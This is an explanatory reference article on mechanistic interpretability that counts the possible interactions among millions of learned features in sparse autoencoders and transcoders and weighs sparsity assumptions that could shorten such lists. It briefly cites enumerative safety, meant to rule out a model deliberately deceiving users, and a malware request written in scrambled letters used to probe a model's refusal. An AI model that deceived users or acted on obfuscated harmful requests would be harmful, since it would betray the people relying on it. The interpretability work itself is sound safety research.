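# Counting the interactions among millions of learned features in neural networks

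## Learned features and four kinds of interaction

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the calculations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the field's aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, perhaps in a format as explicit as pseudocode. Researchers often start by breaking a network's internal activity into features, which are patterns that respond to recognisable properties of the input, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge or a number that ends in 6. They can now extract millions of features from a single model and inspect each one individually. But the model's behaviour also depends on how features combine, and there are far more combinations than features. Nobody yet knows whether the combinations that matter could be listed, partly because researchers use "interaction"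 to mean several different things.

### Superposition

The features discussed here come mostly from transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. Each layer in turn adds to this list, which is called the residual stream. The attention part of a layer carries information from one token to another. The other part, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms each token's numbers separately, using many simple units called neurons.

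Neurons in language models rarely respond to only one concept, so they are not the obvious things to inspect. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offered an explanation that much later work builds on. They treated each feature as a direction in the space of possible activations, so that several active features produce a weighted sum of their directions. A space of *m* dimensions can hold only *m* mutually orthogonal directions, but many more that are nearly orthogonal. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not orthogonal. This causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, others that share its dimensions look slightly active too.

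To show that this can happen, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features through a narrow layer and then recover it. In one case, five features had to pass through two dimensions. When the features were active often, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When they were rarely active, it kept more of them in overlapping directions, and a ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero) removed much of the resulting interference. Overlap works better for rare features because they are seldom active at the same time. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far these results from synthetic data apply to real networks.

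### Dictionaries, L0 and virtual weights

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to undo superposition after the fact. It learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe the steps. Given an activation vector **x**, the encoder computes the activity of each feature *i*:

*f*ᵢ(**x**) = ReLU(**w**ᵢ · **x** + *b*ᵢ)

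The decoder then multiplies each feature's activity by that feature's direction **d**ᵢ and adds the results to a constant vector **b**:

**x̂** = **b** + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ

Training minimises ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(**x**) ‖**d**ᵢ‖, averaged over many tokens. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises total activity, which drives most features to zero on most tokens. The *n* learned features together are called the dictionary, and its L0 is the average number of features active on a token.

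Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, of about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. In all three, L0 (the average number of features active on a token) was below 300. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Because of this gap, some researchers call a learned unit a "latent" to distinguish it from whatever the model itself uses.

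The number of features, *n*, is also uncertain. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary did not fire in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million that did (calculation for this reference). In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the number found in Claude 3 Sonnet at over 30 million, which seems to include the features that did not fire. He also thought even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

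An SAE describes the state of a model at one point, but not how that state produces the next. To capture that step, a transcoder takes the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, again through a few active features. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained CLTs on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLT for the small model had 10 million features and an L0 of 88. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features and an L0 of 235, so about one feature in 128,000 is active on an average token (calculation for this reference).

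These dictionaries are imperfect substitutes. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the small model's MLPs with the 10-million-feature CLT, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of their test prompts. They had chosen prompts that the model answers correctly but without high confidence, so the test was harder than one on average text.

What a transcoder offers in return is a way to calculate how one feature affects another. The virtual weight from feature *s* to a later feature *t* is the direct linear effect of *s* on *t*, and one finds it by multiplying the matrices between them. For a CLT this comes down to an inner product:

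*V*(*s*, *t*) = ⟨ sum of the decoder vectors of *s* at the layers before *t*, encoder vector of *t* ⟩

A virtual weight is the same for every prompt. On a particular prompt, the contribution of *s* to *t* along this path is the virtual weight times the activity of *s*. Attention can also carry contributions from *s* to *t*, and these vary with the prompt. A practical difficulty is that almost every pair of features has some virtual weight, because millions of features share one residual stream. These weights include interference weights, which play no useful part in the model's behaviour.

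### Enumerative safety

Researchers wanted a full list of features from early on for safety reasons. Elhage and colleagues wanted good reason to be confident that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive its users. Testing cannot provide this because it covers only the inputs that somebody tried. They suggested that a complete list of features would give "a universal quantifier over the fundamental units of neural network computation". Researchers could then make statements about everything the model computes, including dangers nobody had thought to test for. Enumerative safety is the hope that they could list all of a model's features, check that none does harm, and conclude that the model is safe.

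In a footnote, Elhage and colleagues conceded that a list of features would not be enough. A model that represents the world has to represent the unpleasant things in it, so finding a feature for deception proves little. The useful claim would be that no such feature takes part in certain circuits. A circuit is a group of connected features that carries out some computation, so this claim is already about combinations of features.

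In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) explained why features looked like the right units. The volume of activation space grows exponentially with its dimensions, so nobody can examine it point by point. Features avoid this problem if people can reason about them independently. Olah called the route from a complete feature set to safety claims vague and highly speculative, and he worried that there might be too many features to understand. He hoped they would fall into organised families. His argument depends mostly on independence. If each feature's effect is independent of the others, *n* descriptions are enough for *n* features, but some of the exponential growth returns to the extent that it isn't.

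Researchers' ambitions have changed since 2021, when the founders of the Transformer Circuits Thread asked whether people could reverse engineer language models into human-understandable programs. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team judged that near-complete reverse engineering was still far out of reach, but did not rule it out. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, described the team's shift to problems where it can measure its success. At Anthropic, Amodei set the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. Anthropic now describes mapping internal mechanisms as its early work and puts more emphasis on applying its methods to real models.

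### Four meanings of "interaction"

Researchers may mean any of the following when they write that two features interact.

- **Co-activation.** The two features are active on the same token. This depends on the text as much as on the model.
- **Direct weight.** One feature raises or lowers the other through a virtual weight. This is a property of the parameters and holds whatever the text.
- **Joint effect.** The effect of both features on the output differs from the sum of their separate effects. If *f*(*a*, *b*) is the output when the features have activities *a* and *b*, and each is either off (0) or on (1), the size of the joint effect is *f*(1,1) − *f*(1,0) − *f*(0,1) + *f*(0,0).
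- **Conjunction.** A later unit computes a logical combination of the two, for instance by being active only when both are.

A small function shows that these kinds of interaction can differ. Suppose the output is *a* + *b* + 3*ab*, where *a* and *b* are features in the same layer. Each feature alone raises the output by 1, and both together raise it by 5, so the joint effect is 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3. Neither feature has a direct weight to the other. The formula doesn't determine whether the features co-activate. If no text ever activates both, the joint effect is still 3, but observing the model without intervening won't reveal it.

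The formula doesn't determine whether there is a conjunction either, because two different hidden units can produce the same outputs, as this calculation for the reference shows. The calculation assumes that features are strictly on or off, which real features are not.

| *a* | *b* | Output *a* + *b* + 3*ab* | Hidden unit *h* = ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) | Hidden unit *g* = ReLU(*a* + *b* − 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
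| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1.5 |

A network can compute the output as *a* + *b* + 3*h*, where the unit *h* is a conjunction because it is active only when both features are. Another network can compute −2(*a* + *b*) + 6*g* and produce the same output for all four combinations of the features, even though *g* responds to either feature alone. Both networks have a joint effect of 3, but only the first contains a conjunction. Conversely, if a network contains *h* but *h* has zero weight in the output, the network has a conjunction with no joint effect on that output.

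Suppose two features *c* and *d* are always active together, and the output is 2*c* + 2*d*. Their co-activation is as strong as it can be, but their joint effect is 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0, so someone who understands each feature separately understands the pair. Observation alone cannot establish this, because the function 4*cd* also gives 0 when both features are off and 4 when both are on, and no other cases occur. To tell the functions apart, a researcher has to switch one feature off artificially and leave the other on.

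The size of a joint effect also depends on the scale of measurement. Language models assign each possible next token a raw score, the logit, and then convert logits to probabilities. Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, one with a logit 4 below the other's, and each of two features closes the gap by 2. The effects add on the logit scale. On the probability scale, either feature alone raises the lower token from 1.8% to 11.9%, while both together raise it to 50%, far more than the two separate gains combined (calculation for this reference). Counting joint effects therefore requires choosing an output and a scale first.

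### The four kinds in a real model

Direct weights can matter most between features that are rarely active together. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found features that lead the model to say it can't answer a question, and features for familiar people and topics that suppress them. When the suppression works, the two kinds of feature are not active together. The weights between them still help explain why the model sometimes hallucinates, and Ameisen and colleagues warn that a search guided by co-activation would miss such connections.

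Direct weights also produce joint effects. On a given prompt, with attention held fixed, the contributions to a CLT feature add up, and the feature becomes active only if the total exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 1.5 and two earlier features contribute 1 each, neither can activate the later feature without the other. A full table of weights and thresholds would determine all of these effects, but someone would still have to work out which sets of features push which targets over their thresholds.

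The clearest conjunctions in *Circuit Tracing* come from arithmetic. Given the sum 36 + 59, Haiku activates a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and this feature promotes answers ending in 5. When Ameisen and colleagues inhibited the features for the final 6, the combined feature also became less active, while the pathway for the rough size of the answer stayed mostly intact. The model then confidently gave 98 instead of 95.

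Such features are needed because a single feature that took its input directly from the two numbers could not fire for every sum equal to 5 and no others. Suppose it fired for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Each number adds its own contribution, so the totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same amount as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If both totals in the first pair exceed the threshold, at least one in the second pair must too, and the feature fires on a wrong sum. Intermediate features for particular pairs of digits avoid this. They also turn a combination into an entry in the dictionary, where someone reading the list could find it.

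Attention does not fit this additive picture, because how strongly one token attends to another depends on products of features at the two tokens. The natural unit of explanation is therefore a pair of features, and Ameisen and colleagues expect complexity to grow quadratically in any attempt to account for these pairs. Their graphs treat attention as given. For example, when Haiku picked 1945 from a list of possible years for the end of the Second World War, the graph linked the letter B to the correct option but did not show how the model identified that option as correct.

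A person who understood every feature individually would know what happens when each one is switched on alone. That is enough to predict the combined effect of a pair like *c* and *d*, but for *a* and *b* it gives 2 when the right answer is 5. The list of features does not show which kind of pair is which, and a dictionary of 30 million features has about 450 trillion pairs, not counting larger sets. How many of these combinations must someone understand in addition to the individual features?

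## How many pairs, triples and larger sets exist

The figure of 450 trillion pairs comes from a standard formula. In a dictionary of *n* features, the number of different sets of *k* features is

C(*n*, *k*) = *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2) … (*n* − *k* + 1) / *k*!

There are *n* choices for the first feature, *n* − 1 for the second, and so on. Dividing by *k*! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*) removes repeats, because picking *a* then *b* gives the same pair as picking *b* then *a*.

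When *n* is much larger than *k*, each of the *k* factors in the numerator is almost equal to *n*, so the count is close to *n*ᵏ/*k*! and doubling *n* multiplies it by about 2ᵏ. Doubling the number of features gives about four times as many pairs, eight times as many triples and a thousand times as many sets of ten.

| Features in the dictionary | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 1.3 × 10⁸ | 7.3 × 10¹¹ |
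| 1 million | 5.0 × 10¹¹ | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| 30 million | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | 4.5 × 10²¹ |
| 1 billion | 5.0 × 10¹⁷ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |

The first row is a common size for a small dictionary, and the last is Amodei's guess at the number of concepts in even a small model. From the first row to the third, the number of features grows by a factor of about 1,800, the number of pairs by 3.4 million and the number of triples by 6 billion. A dictionary of 30 million features has about 2 × 10³⁵ sets of five. In total, it has 2 to the power of 30 million subsets, a number with about nine million digits (calculations for this reference).

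Some kinds of interaction are impossible for some pairs, but excluding those pairs barely reduces the count. For example, a direct weight in a CLT runs from an earlier layer to a later one, so two features in the same layer cannot have one. The 10-million-feature CLT for the small 18-layer model has features in 17 layers. If they are spread evenly, this restriction excludes one pair in 17 and leaves about 47 trillion of the 50 trillion (calculation for this reference).

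### The sizes of published dictionaries

Anthropic's largest published dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku, from March 2025, has 30 million features across all layers. The older one for Claude 3 Sonnet is nominally larger, with 33,554,432 features in a single layer, but about 65% of those are dead (they never fired in the test sample). Templeton and colleagues also trained two smaller dictionaries, in which about 2% and 35% of features were dead. From the smallest of the three to the largest, the nominal size grew 32-fold, but the number of live features grew only about 11-fold. The number of live pairs therefore grew about 130-fold, compared with about 1,000-fold if dead features are included (calculation for this reference).

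No larger dictionary appears to have been published between then and October 2026, though companies may have trained some in private. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released SAEs of up to 1 million features for Google's Gemma 3 models. Its CLTs, trained only for the two smallest models, stop at 512,000 features. One reason is that large CLTs are expensive, since the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training CLTs, demonstrated 65,536 features per layer on a small Llama model. At that width, a model would need more than 450 layers to reach 30 million features. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used only 16K or 65K features per dictionary for Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, and reached millions by training many dictionaries.

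### Possible sets and active sets

Only a tiny fraction of a dictionary's features are active on any one token. The table compares the number of possible pairs with the number active on one token in four dictionaries. The Qwen dictionary is one that He and colleagues trained, and the Gemma 2 figures come from Neuronpedia's feature-browsing page *12-GEMMASCOPE-RES-1M*. The pair counts were calculated for this report.

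| Dictionary | Features | L0 | Possible pairs | Active pairs on one token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, SAE | 16,384 | 80 | 1.3 × 10⁸ | 3,160 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAE for layer 12 | 1,048,576 | 107 | 5.5 × 10¹¹ | 5,671 |
| 18-layer model, CLT | 10 million | 88 | 5.0 × 10¹³ | 3,828 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, CLT | 30 million | 235 | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | 27,495 |

From the first row to the last, the number of possible pairs grows by a factor of more than three million, while the number of active pairs grows by a factor of about nine. On a token where 235 of Haiku's features are active, about one possible pair in 16 billion is active. The same token has about 2.1 million active triples and 124 million active sets of four. Counting subsets of every size gives 2²³⁵, or about 5.5 × 10⁷⁰, which is too many to go through even on a single token, so anyone listing the sets that matter needs a reason to stop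 at small ones.

These active counts are slightly too low as averages, because L0 is an average and tokens with many active features raise the average pair count more than tokens with few lower it. If the number of active features had a mean of 235 and a standard deviation of 100, the average token would have about 32,500 active pairs (calculation for this reference).

A more serious problem is that researchers partly choose L0. Ameisen and colleagues aimed for values in the low hundreds because those gave results they could interpret. In Haiku, L0 rose with dictionary size unless they also raised the penalty on activity, so they raised it. The near-constant L0 of published dictionaries is therefore not a reliable measure of how many concepts a model uses at once.

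Features on one token can also affect features on later tokens. A prompt of 20 tokens with 235 active features on each has 4,700 active features, counting a feature once for each token it is active on. Direct effects run only from earlier layers to later ones and never back to an earlier token, which leaves roughly 5 million possible connections (calculation for this reference). Ameisen and colleagues likewise found that their graphs can have millions of connections even for short prompts.

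### How often a text corpus shows each set

Not all possible sets become active, so one shortcut is to ignore those that never occur in real text. This works only if the text is long enough to include the sets that matter. A simple model gives a rough estimate of the length needed.

Suppose that all *n* features fire equally often. Since L0 of them are active on an average token, each must be active on a share L0/*n* of tokens. Suppose also that they fire independently. Both features in a given pair are then active on a share (L0/*n*)² of tokens, and in a corpus of *T* tokens the expected number of co-activations is

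*T* × (L0/*n*)²

For a set of *k* features the exponent is *k* instead of 2.

Ameisen and colleagues trained the largest Haiku dictionary on about 16 billion tokens. With L0 = 235 and *n* = 30 million, the expected number of co-activations over that corpus is 0.98 for a pair and 0.000008 for a triple. Under the same assumptions, about 37% of pairs would never occur, about as many would occur exactly once, and only a tiny fraction of triples would occur at all. Seeing an average triple once would take about 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens, or 130,000 times the training corpus (calculations for this reference).

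Small dictionaries are much easier to cover. He and colleagues set aside 1 billion tokens to evaluate theirs. For a dictionary of 16,384 features with an L0 of 80, the expected count over those tokens is about 24,000 for a pair, 116 for a triple and 0.6 for a set of four. Setting the expected count to 1 and solving for *k* gives the largest set that a corpus can sample:

*k* = log *T* / log(*n*/L0)

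The answer is about 3.9 for the small Qwen dictionary and 2.0 for Haiku's (calculations for this reference). More text raises these numbers very little, because each extra feature in the set multiplies the text required by *n*/L0, about 128,000 in Haiku's dictionary.

Both assumptions are false for real features. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examines latents that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens, whereas an average feature in the Haiku dictionary is active on one token in 128,000. Even if features fired independently, two each active on a tenth of tokens would co-activate 160 million times in 16 billion tokens, while two each active on one token in ten million would have an expected co-activation count of 0.00016. Real features also tend to fire together when they concern the same subject.

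The conclusion about triples holds despite these objections because it follows from counting alone. If 235 features are active on every token, 16 billion tokens contain about 3.4 × 10¹⁶ occurrences of triples. There are 4.5 × 10²¹ possible triples, so at most one in about 130,000 can occur, whichever features fire together. The same tokens contain 4.4 × 10¹⁴ occurrences of pairs, or about one for each possible pair (calculations for this reference). The assumptions of independence and equal firing rates affect only how those occurrences are distributed. If some pairs occur thousands of times, many others must never occur in these tokens.

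A set that never occurs in 16 billion tokens may still occur later, since a widely used model processes far more text than that. Its absence from the corpus shows that it is rare, but not what the model would do if it occurred.

### What attention adds

The co-activation counts above cover features on the same token, but attention also combines features on different tokens. An attention layer contains several heads, each with its own weights. For the current token, a head calculates a score for that token and every earlier one. The softmax function turns these scores into shares that add up to 1, and the head copies information from each token in proportion to its share.

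Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, worked out how to break these scores down into features. Let **x** be the residual stream at the current token (the query) and **y** the residual stream at the token it may attend to (the key). In a standard attention layer the score is

*s* = **x**ᵀ**W** **y**

where **W** is a matrix that combines the head's query weights and key weights. An SAE breaks each of them into feature directions **d**ᵢ with activities *f*ᵢ, a constant vector and an error. Substituting both sums and multiplying out gives

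*s* = Σᵢ Σⱼ *f*ᵢ(**x**) *f*ⱼ(**y**) (**d**ᵢᵀ**W** **d**ⱼ) + terms that involve the constant or the errors

Each term in the double sum pairs one feature at the query with one at the key. The number in brackets is a fixed weight for that pair in that head. If *A* features are active on each token, the score has (*A* + 2)² terms, because the constant and the error each count as one more feature. *A*² of these terms involve two actual features.

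In a context of 1,000 tokens, each token can attend to itself and to every earlier token, which makes 500,500 pairs of positions. If 100 features are active on each token, which is within the range of published SAEs, each pair of positions has 10,000 pairs of features, and a single head has about 5 billion active terms. The same context has only about 5 million pairs of features on the same token. With 235 active features per token, each head would have 28 billion terms, and doubling the context length multiplies the total by four (calculations for this reference).

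A feature at the query plays a different role from the same feature at the key, so order matters and a feature can pair with itself. Each attention head therefore has *n*² weights for *n* features, about twice the number of unordered pairs of distinct features. Many models also use rotary position embeddings, which make each weight depend on the positions of the two tokens.

A single list of pairs for all heads would not be enough, because the same pair can have opposite effects in different heads. Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku whether the colour of a banana is yellow. In one group of heads, "yellow" at the query and "banana" at the key raised the attention score, while "red" and "banana" lowered it. In another group, both effects were reversed. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one at the input to these heads, the model's answer changed from yes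 to no.

The method also filled the gap in the question about the end of the Second World War. The heads that carried the answer attended to tokens with "correct answer" features, and did so more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer.

In some cases, most of the possible terms seem to matter little. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary", Haiku continues with "Sue". Two kinds of feature at the query and two at the key make four combinations. Kamath and colleagues found strong contributions from "Mary" paired with "token after Mary" and from "name of an aunt or uncle" paired with itself, but weak ones from the other two combinations. They called this picture a dramatic oversimplification because several other pairs of features also contributed. One favourable example is also weak evidence of how many terms matter across all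 prompts.

Pairs of features explain the score between two tokens but not fully where a head attends, because softmax makes each token's share of attention depend on the scores of all the others. A pair can therefore matter by drawing attention away from other tokens. For the last token in the 1,000-token example, about 10 million terms in each head jointly determine how attention is divided. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the negative contributions but have no automatic way to pick out the important ones. What the head then copies depends on further features at the attended token, so a full account can involve at least three features: one at the query, one at the key and one whose information the head copies.

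Heads in successive layers can also pass information along a chain. At each layer, information either stays in the residual stream or moves through one of the heads. With 16 heads per layer and ten layers between two features, there are 17¹⁰ routes, or about 2 trillion, before counting the different tokens a route could pass through (calculation for this reference). Kamath and colleagues avoided this growth by using SAE features at every layer, so that each connection crosses only one attention layer. But they lost the linear connections through MLPs that transcoders provide, and the resulting explanations may hold only for the prompt being studied.

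## Sparsity assumptions that would shorten the list

These counts include many combinations that don't affect what the model does. A list of only the combinations that matter could be much shorter, but only if the model is sparse in some way. The table gives five assumptions about how the model might be sparse. Anyone who relies on them has to choose values for the limits *c*, *r*, *k* and ε.

| Assumption | Statement | Length of the list |
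|---|---|---|
| Sparse co-activation | No feature is ever active on the same token as more than *c* others | At most *nc*/2 pairs |
| Small fan-in | Each downstream feature depends appreciably on at most *r* upstream features | At most *nr* connections |
| Low order | Each effect is a sum of terms that involve at most *k* features each | At most C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *k*) sets |
| Negligible remainder | Removing everything off the list changes the model's output by at most ε in total | As many entries as it takes to reach ε |
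| Transfer | The list is as accurate on inputs unlike the sample as it is on the sample | No extra entries |

### What the assumptions mean

**Sparse co-activation.** If each of 30 million features is ever active with at most 1,000 others, then at most 15 billion of the 450 trillion possible pairs co-activate. But counting only these pairs can miss strong inhibitory weights, because one feature can keep the other from activating. In Haiku, for example, features for familiar people suppress "can't answer" features.

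To filter out interference weights, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how strongly the two features fire together. If one feature always suppresses the other, that measure is zero, so the filter removes their connection along with the interference. They suggest looking for inactive features that are "one ablation away" from being active, meaning that switching off one other feature would activate them.

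The **small fan-in** assumption is that only a few earlier features appreciably affect each feature. It needs a cutoff for "appreciably", because almost every pair of features has some virtual weight. Researchers can also impose a small fan-in during training. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes the idea as using many more neurons but giving each only a few dozen connections. In one model, two neurons and two attention channels did most of the computation for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. These four components had 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task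 used nine of them.

Such models are very inefficient to train, and Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. In an ordinary model, the fan-in depends partly on the dictionaries. *SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers usually train each layer's SAE separately. If one SAE has a single feature where the next has several narrower ones, the extra connections between them come from the SAEs, not the model.

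**Low order.** If features are strictly on (1) or off (0), there is exactly one way to write any output as a sum of products of features:

*f* = *c*₀ + Σ *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + Σ *c*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ + …

The order is the number of features in the largest product that has a nonzero coefficient. The earlier example *a* + *b* + 3*ab* has order 2. Low order alone still leaves a long list, because an order of 2 excludes triples and larger sets but allows all 450 trillion pairs.

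**Negligible remainder.** Fillingham and colleagues test this assumption by ranking the connections between two SAEs and removing all but the strongest. They then use the average KL divergence to measure how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved. Repeating this with different numbers of connections kept shows how long the list must be for each value of ε.

The length of the list depends heavily on the choice of ε. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* expands a one-layer transformer into about 331 million virtual weights. Removing the least effective 70% of them raised the model's prediction error by 0.01 nats (a unit of information), and removing 85% raised it by 0.1 nats. The list therefore has about 99 million entries at a tolerance of 0.01 nats and 50 million at 0.1 nats (calculation for this reference).

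A list that works on the sample may fail on other inputs. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) tested this with transformers trained on bracket-matching and code completion. The simplified versions, made with tools such as clustering, matched the originals more closely on familiar kinds of input than on new ones. In some cases only the original handled the new inputs correctly, and in others only the simplified version did.

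Dictionaries have the same problem. Ameisen and colleagues note that a CLT could reproduce a model's activations perfectly on its training text and still have learned a different function from the model's. When they gave Haiku a request for malware written in scrambled letters, almost everything in the graph at those tokens was error that the CLT could not explain, and they could not trace why the model refused.

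Some explanations do transfer. Gao and colleagues studied a model that decides how many brackets are needed to close a list. They found that it averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so they predicted that a longer list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The prediction held, and longer lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability. *Position* (2026) recommends tests of this kind, in which researchers change the inputs so that the supposed mechanism should still work but rival shortcuts should not.

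### What a fan-in of 100 allows

Assuming small fan-in shortens the list the most. A dictionary of 30 million features has about 9 × 10¹⁴ ordered pairs. If each feature depends on at most 100 others, there are at most 3 × 10⁹ connections, or at most one for every 300,000 ordered pairs.

However, a list of connections doesn't show how the inputs act in combination. A feature with 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs of inputs and 161,700 triples. Across the whole dictionary, that makes about 1.5 × 10¹¹ pairs and 4.9 × 10¹² triples, counting each pair or triple once for every target it shares. Without a limit on order, each target has 2¹⁰⁰ sets of inputs, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A usable list of combinations therefore needs both small fan-in and low order.

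The result is also sensitive to *r*. If the true fan-in were 1,000, there would be ten times as many connections, about 100 times as many pairs and about 1,000 times as many triples (calculations for this reference).

For a CLT with attention held fixed, the effects of these pairs and triples follow from the weights and thresholds, so nobody needs to store them separately.

Small fan-in also applies only to direct connections. If a feature depends on 100 others, and each of those depends on 100 more, it can depend on 10,000 features at two steps and a million at three. At four steps the limit is 100 million, which is more than the dictionary contains. Overlapping inputs or shorter paths would reduce these numbers. On a prompt about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues found an average path length of 2.3 with a CLT and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. But the CLT's paths are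 shorter partly because it merges steps that the model may carry out one after another.

### Why no assumption implies another

Each small example below breaks one of the five assumptions and satisfies the other four, so none of the five follows from the rest. The limits are *c* = 1,000, *r* = 100 and *k* = 2, except where an example breaks them (calculations for this reference).

A feature that is active on a tenth of all tokens violates sparse co-activation, even if it has a single input and affects nothing, because it fires alongside nearly every other feature. If features fire independently, another feature that is active on 100 tokens has about one chance in 38,000 of never firing with it. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* cites earlier work that found latents in real dictionaries active on more than half of all tokens, and any two of those must fire together on some token.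 But a single dense feature adds at most 30 million pairs, so the total for the dictionary could still be small.

Suppose 10,000 features each add 1 to the logit of the same output token, and no two of them are ever active together. If we treat the logit as the downstream feature, its fan-in is 10,000, but its order is only 1 because the effects add up. A list of the 10,000 weights therefore gives the features' effect on the logit exactly for any input. This example depends on the logit being able to take many values. If an output can only be on or off, theorems about Boolean functions show that low order does limit the fan-in.

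Parity has the opposite combination, with small fan-in and high order. The parity of 20 inputs is 1 when an odd number of them are active and 0 otherwise, and an MLP can compute it with 20 ReLU neurons. The fan-in is 20 and there are only 190 pairs of inputs, but the order is 20, the highest possible. All 1,048,575 nonempty sets of inputs have nonzero coefficients, and the coefficient for the full set is −524,288. If each input is on half the time, independently of the others, knowing 19 of them gives no information about the output. A list of all the coefficients is complete and works for every input, but it has more than a million entries for a function of 20 features.

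Omitted effects can add up to a large remainder even when each one is small. Suppose a logit has 100 inputs with a weight of 1 and another 200 with a weight of 0.01. If the cutoff for an appreciable effect is 0.05, the fan-in is 100. If the 200 weak inputs always fire together, the list is wrong by 2 whenever they do, which is twice the largest listed effect. This happens on new text as well as in the sample, so the list transfers with the same error.

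Finally, suppose *a* and *b* in the earlier output *a* + *b* + 3*ab* are never active together in the sample. A list based on that sample would fit every example but miss the joint effect on a new input that activates both. The fan-in and order are both 2, so only the transfer assumption fails.

### When a list is short enough

A list can contain a tiny share of all possible combinations and still be too long to use. Fillingham and colleagues report both the absolute number of connections that matter and their share of the total, partly because adding inactive features lowers the share without removing any connections. How small the absolute number needs to be depends on who or what has to use the list.

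A computer can store all the lists above. Six bytes are enough to record the source and strength of a connection, so 3 × 10⁹ connections take up 18 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. The pairs that share a target need about 0.6 terabytes and the triples about 24 terabytes (calculation for this reference, with four bytes per pair and five per triple). A data centre could hold even a full table of 9 × 10¹⁴ virtual weights, which would take up 1.8 petabytes at two bytes each.

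Filling in such a table may be much harder than storing it. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, considered it intractable to test the effect of removing each virtual weight in a large model. They also worried that researchers would eventually need billions of features. The full table for one billion features would have 10¹⁸ entries.

Language models can read much more than people can. At 1,000 tokens per entry, reading about all 3 × 10⁹ connections would take 3 trillion tokens, and the pairs that share a target would take about 150 trillion (calculation for this reference). But the model must also be able to explain what it reads. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a language model could explain individual weights. They removed one weight at a time from a transformer,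 found the text where the removal changed the transformer's predictions most, and asked a language model to write short programs that identify such text.

To pass, a program had to account for at least 75% of the weight's effect while selecting no more than half of all tokens. In one of the sparse models from Gao and colleagues, 37% of the sampled nonzero weights passed on the text used to write the programs, but only 15% passed reliably on new text. In Pythia-70m, a small ordinary model, the share fell from 12% to 0.4%. The new text came from the same source as the old, so this was an easier test than full transfer. The programs describe only when a weight matters, not what it does. Ordinary weights are harder to interpret than features, so these figures may be too pessimistic for a good dictionary. Still, they show that a language model can process a list without explaining most of it.

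People can review far fewer entries. Someone who spends one minute on each and works 2,000 hours a year can review 120,000 entries. At that rate, reviewing the list of connections would take 25,000 person-years, and reviewing the pairs that share a target would take more than a million (calculation for this reference). A minute is probably too short, since Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of three circuits that they had chosen because they looked simple.

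### What different uses require

Explaining a single answer requires the weakest sparsity assumption. A researcher needs only to identify the features that affected that answer and leave little unexplained on that prompt, however many feature pairs exist elsewhere. Ameisen and colleagues can usually remove about 90% of the features and other nodes in a graph while losing only 20% of the behaviour it explains. The remaining graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

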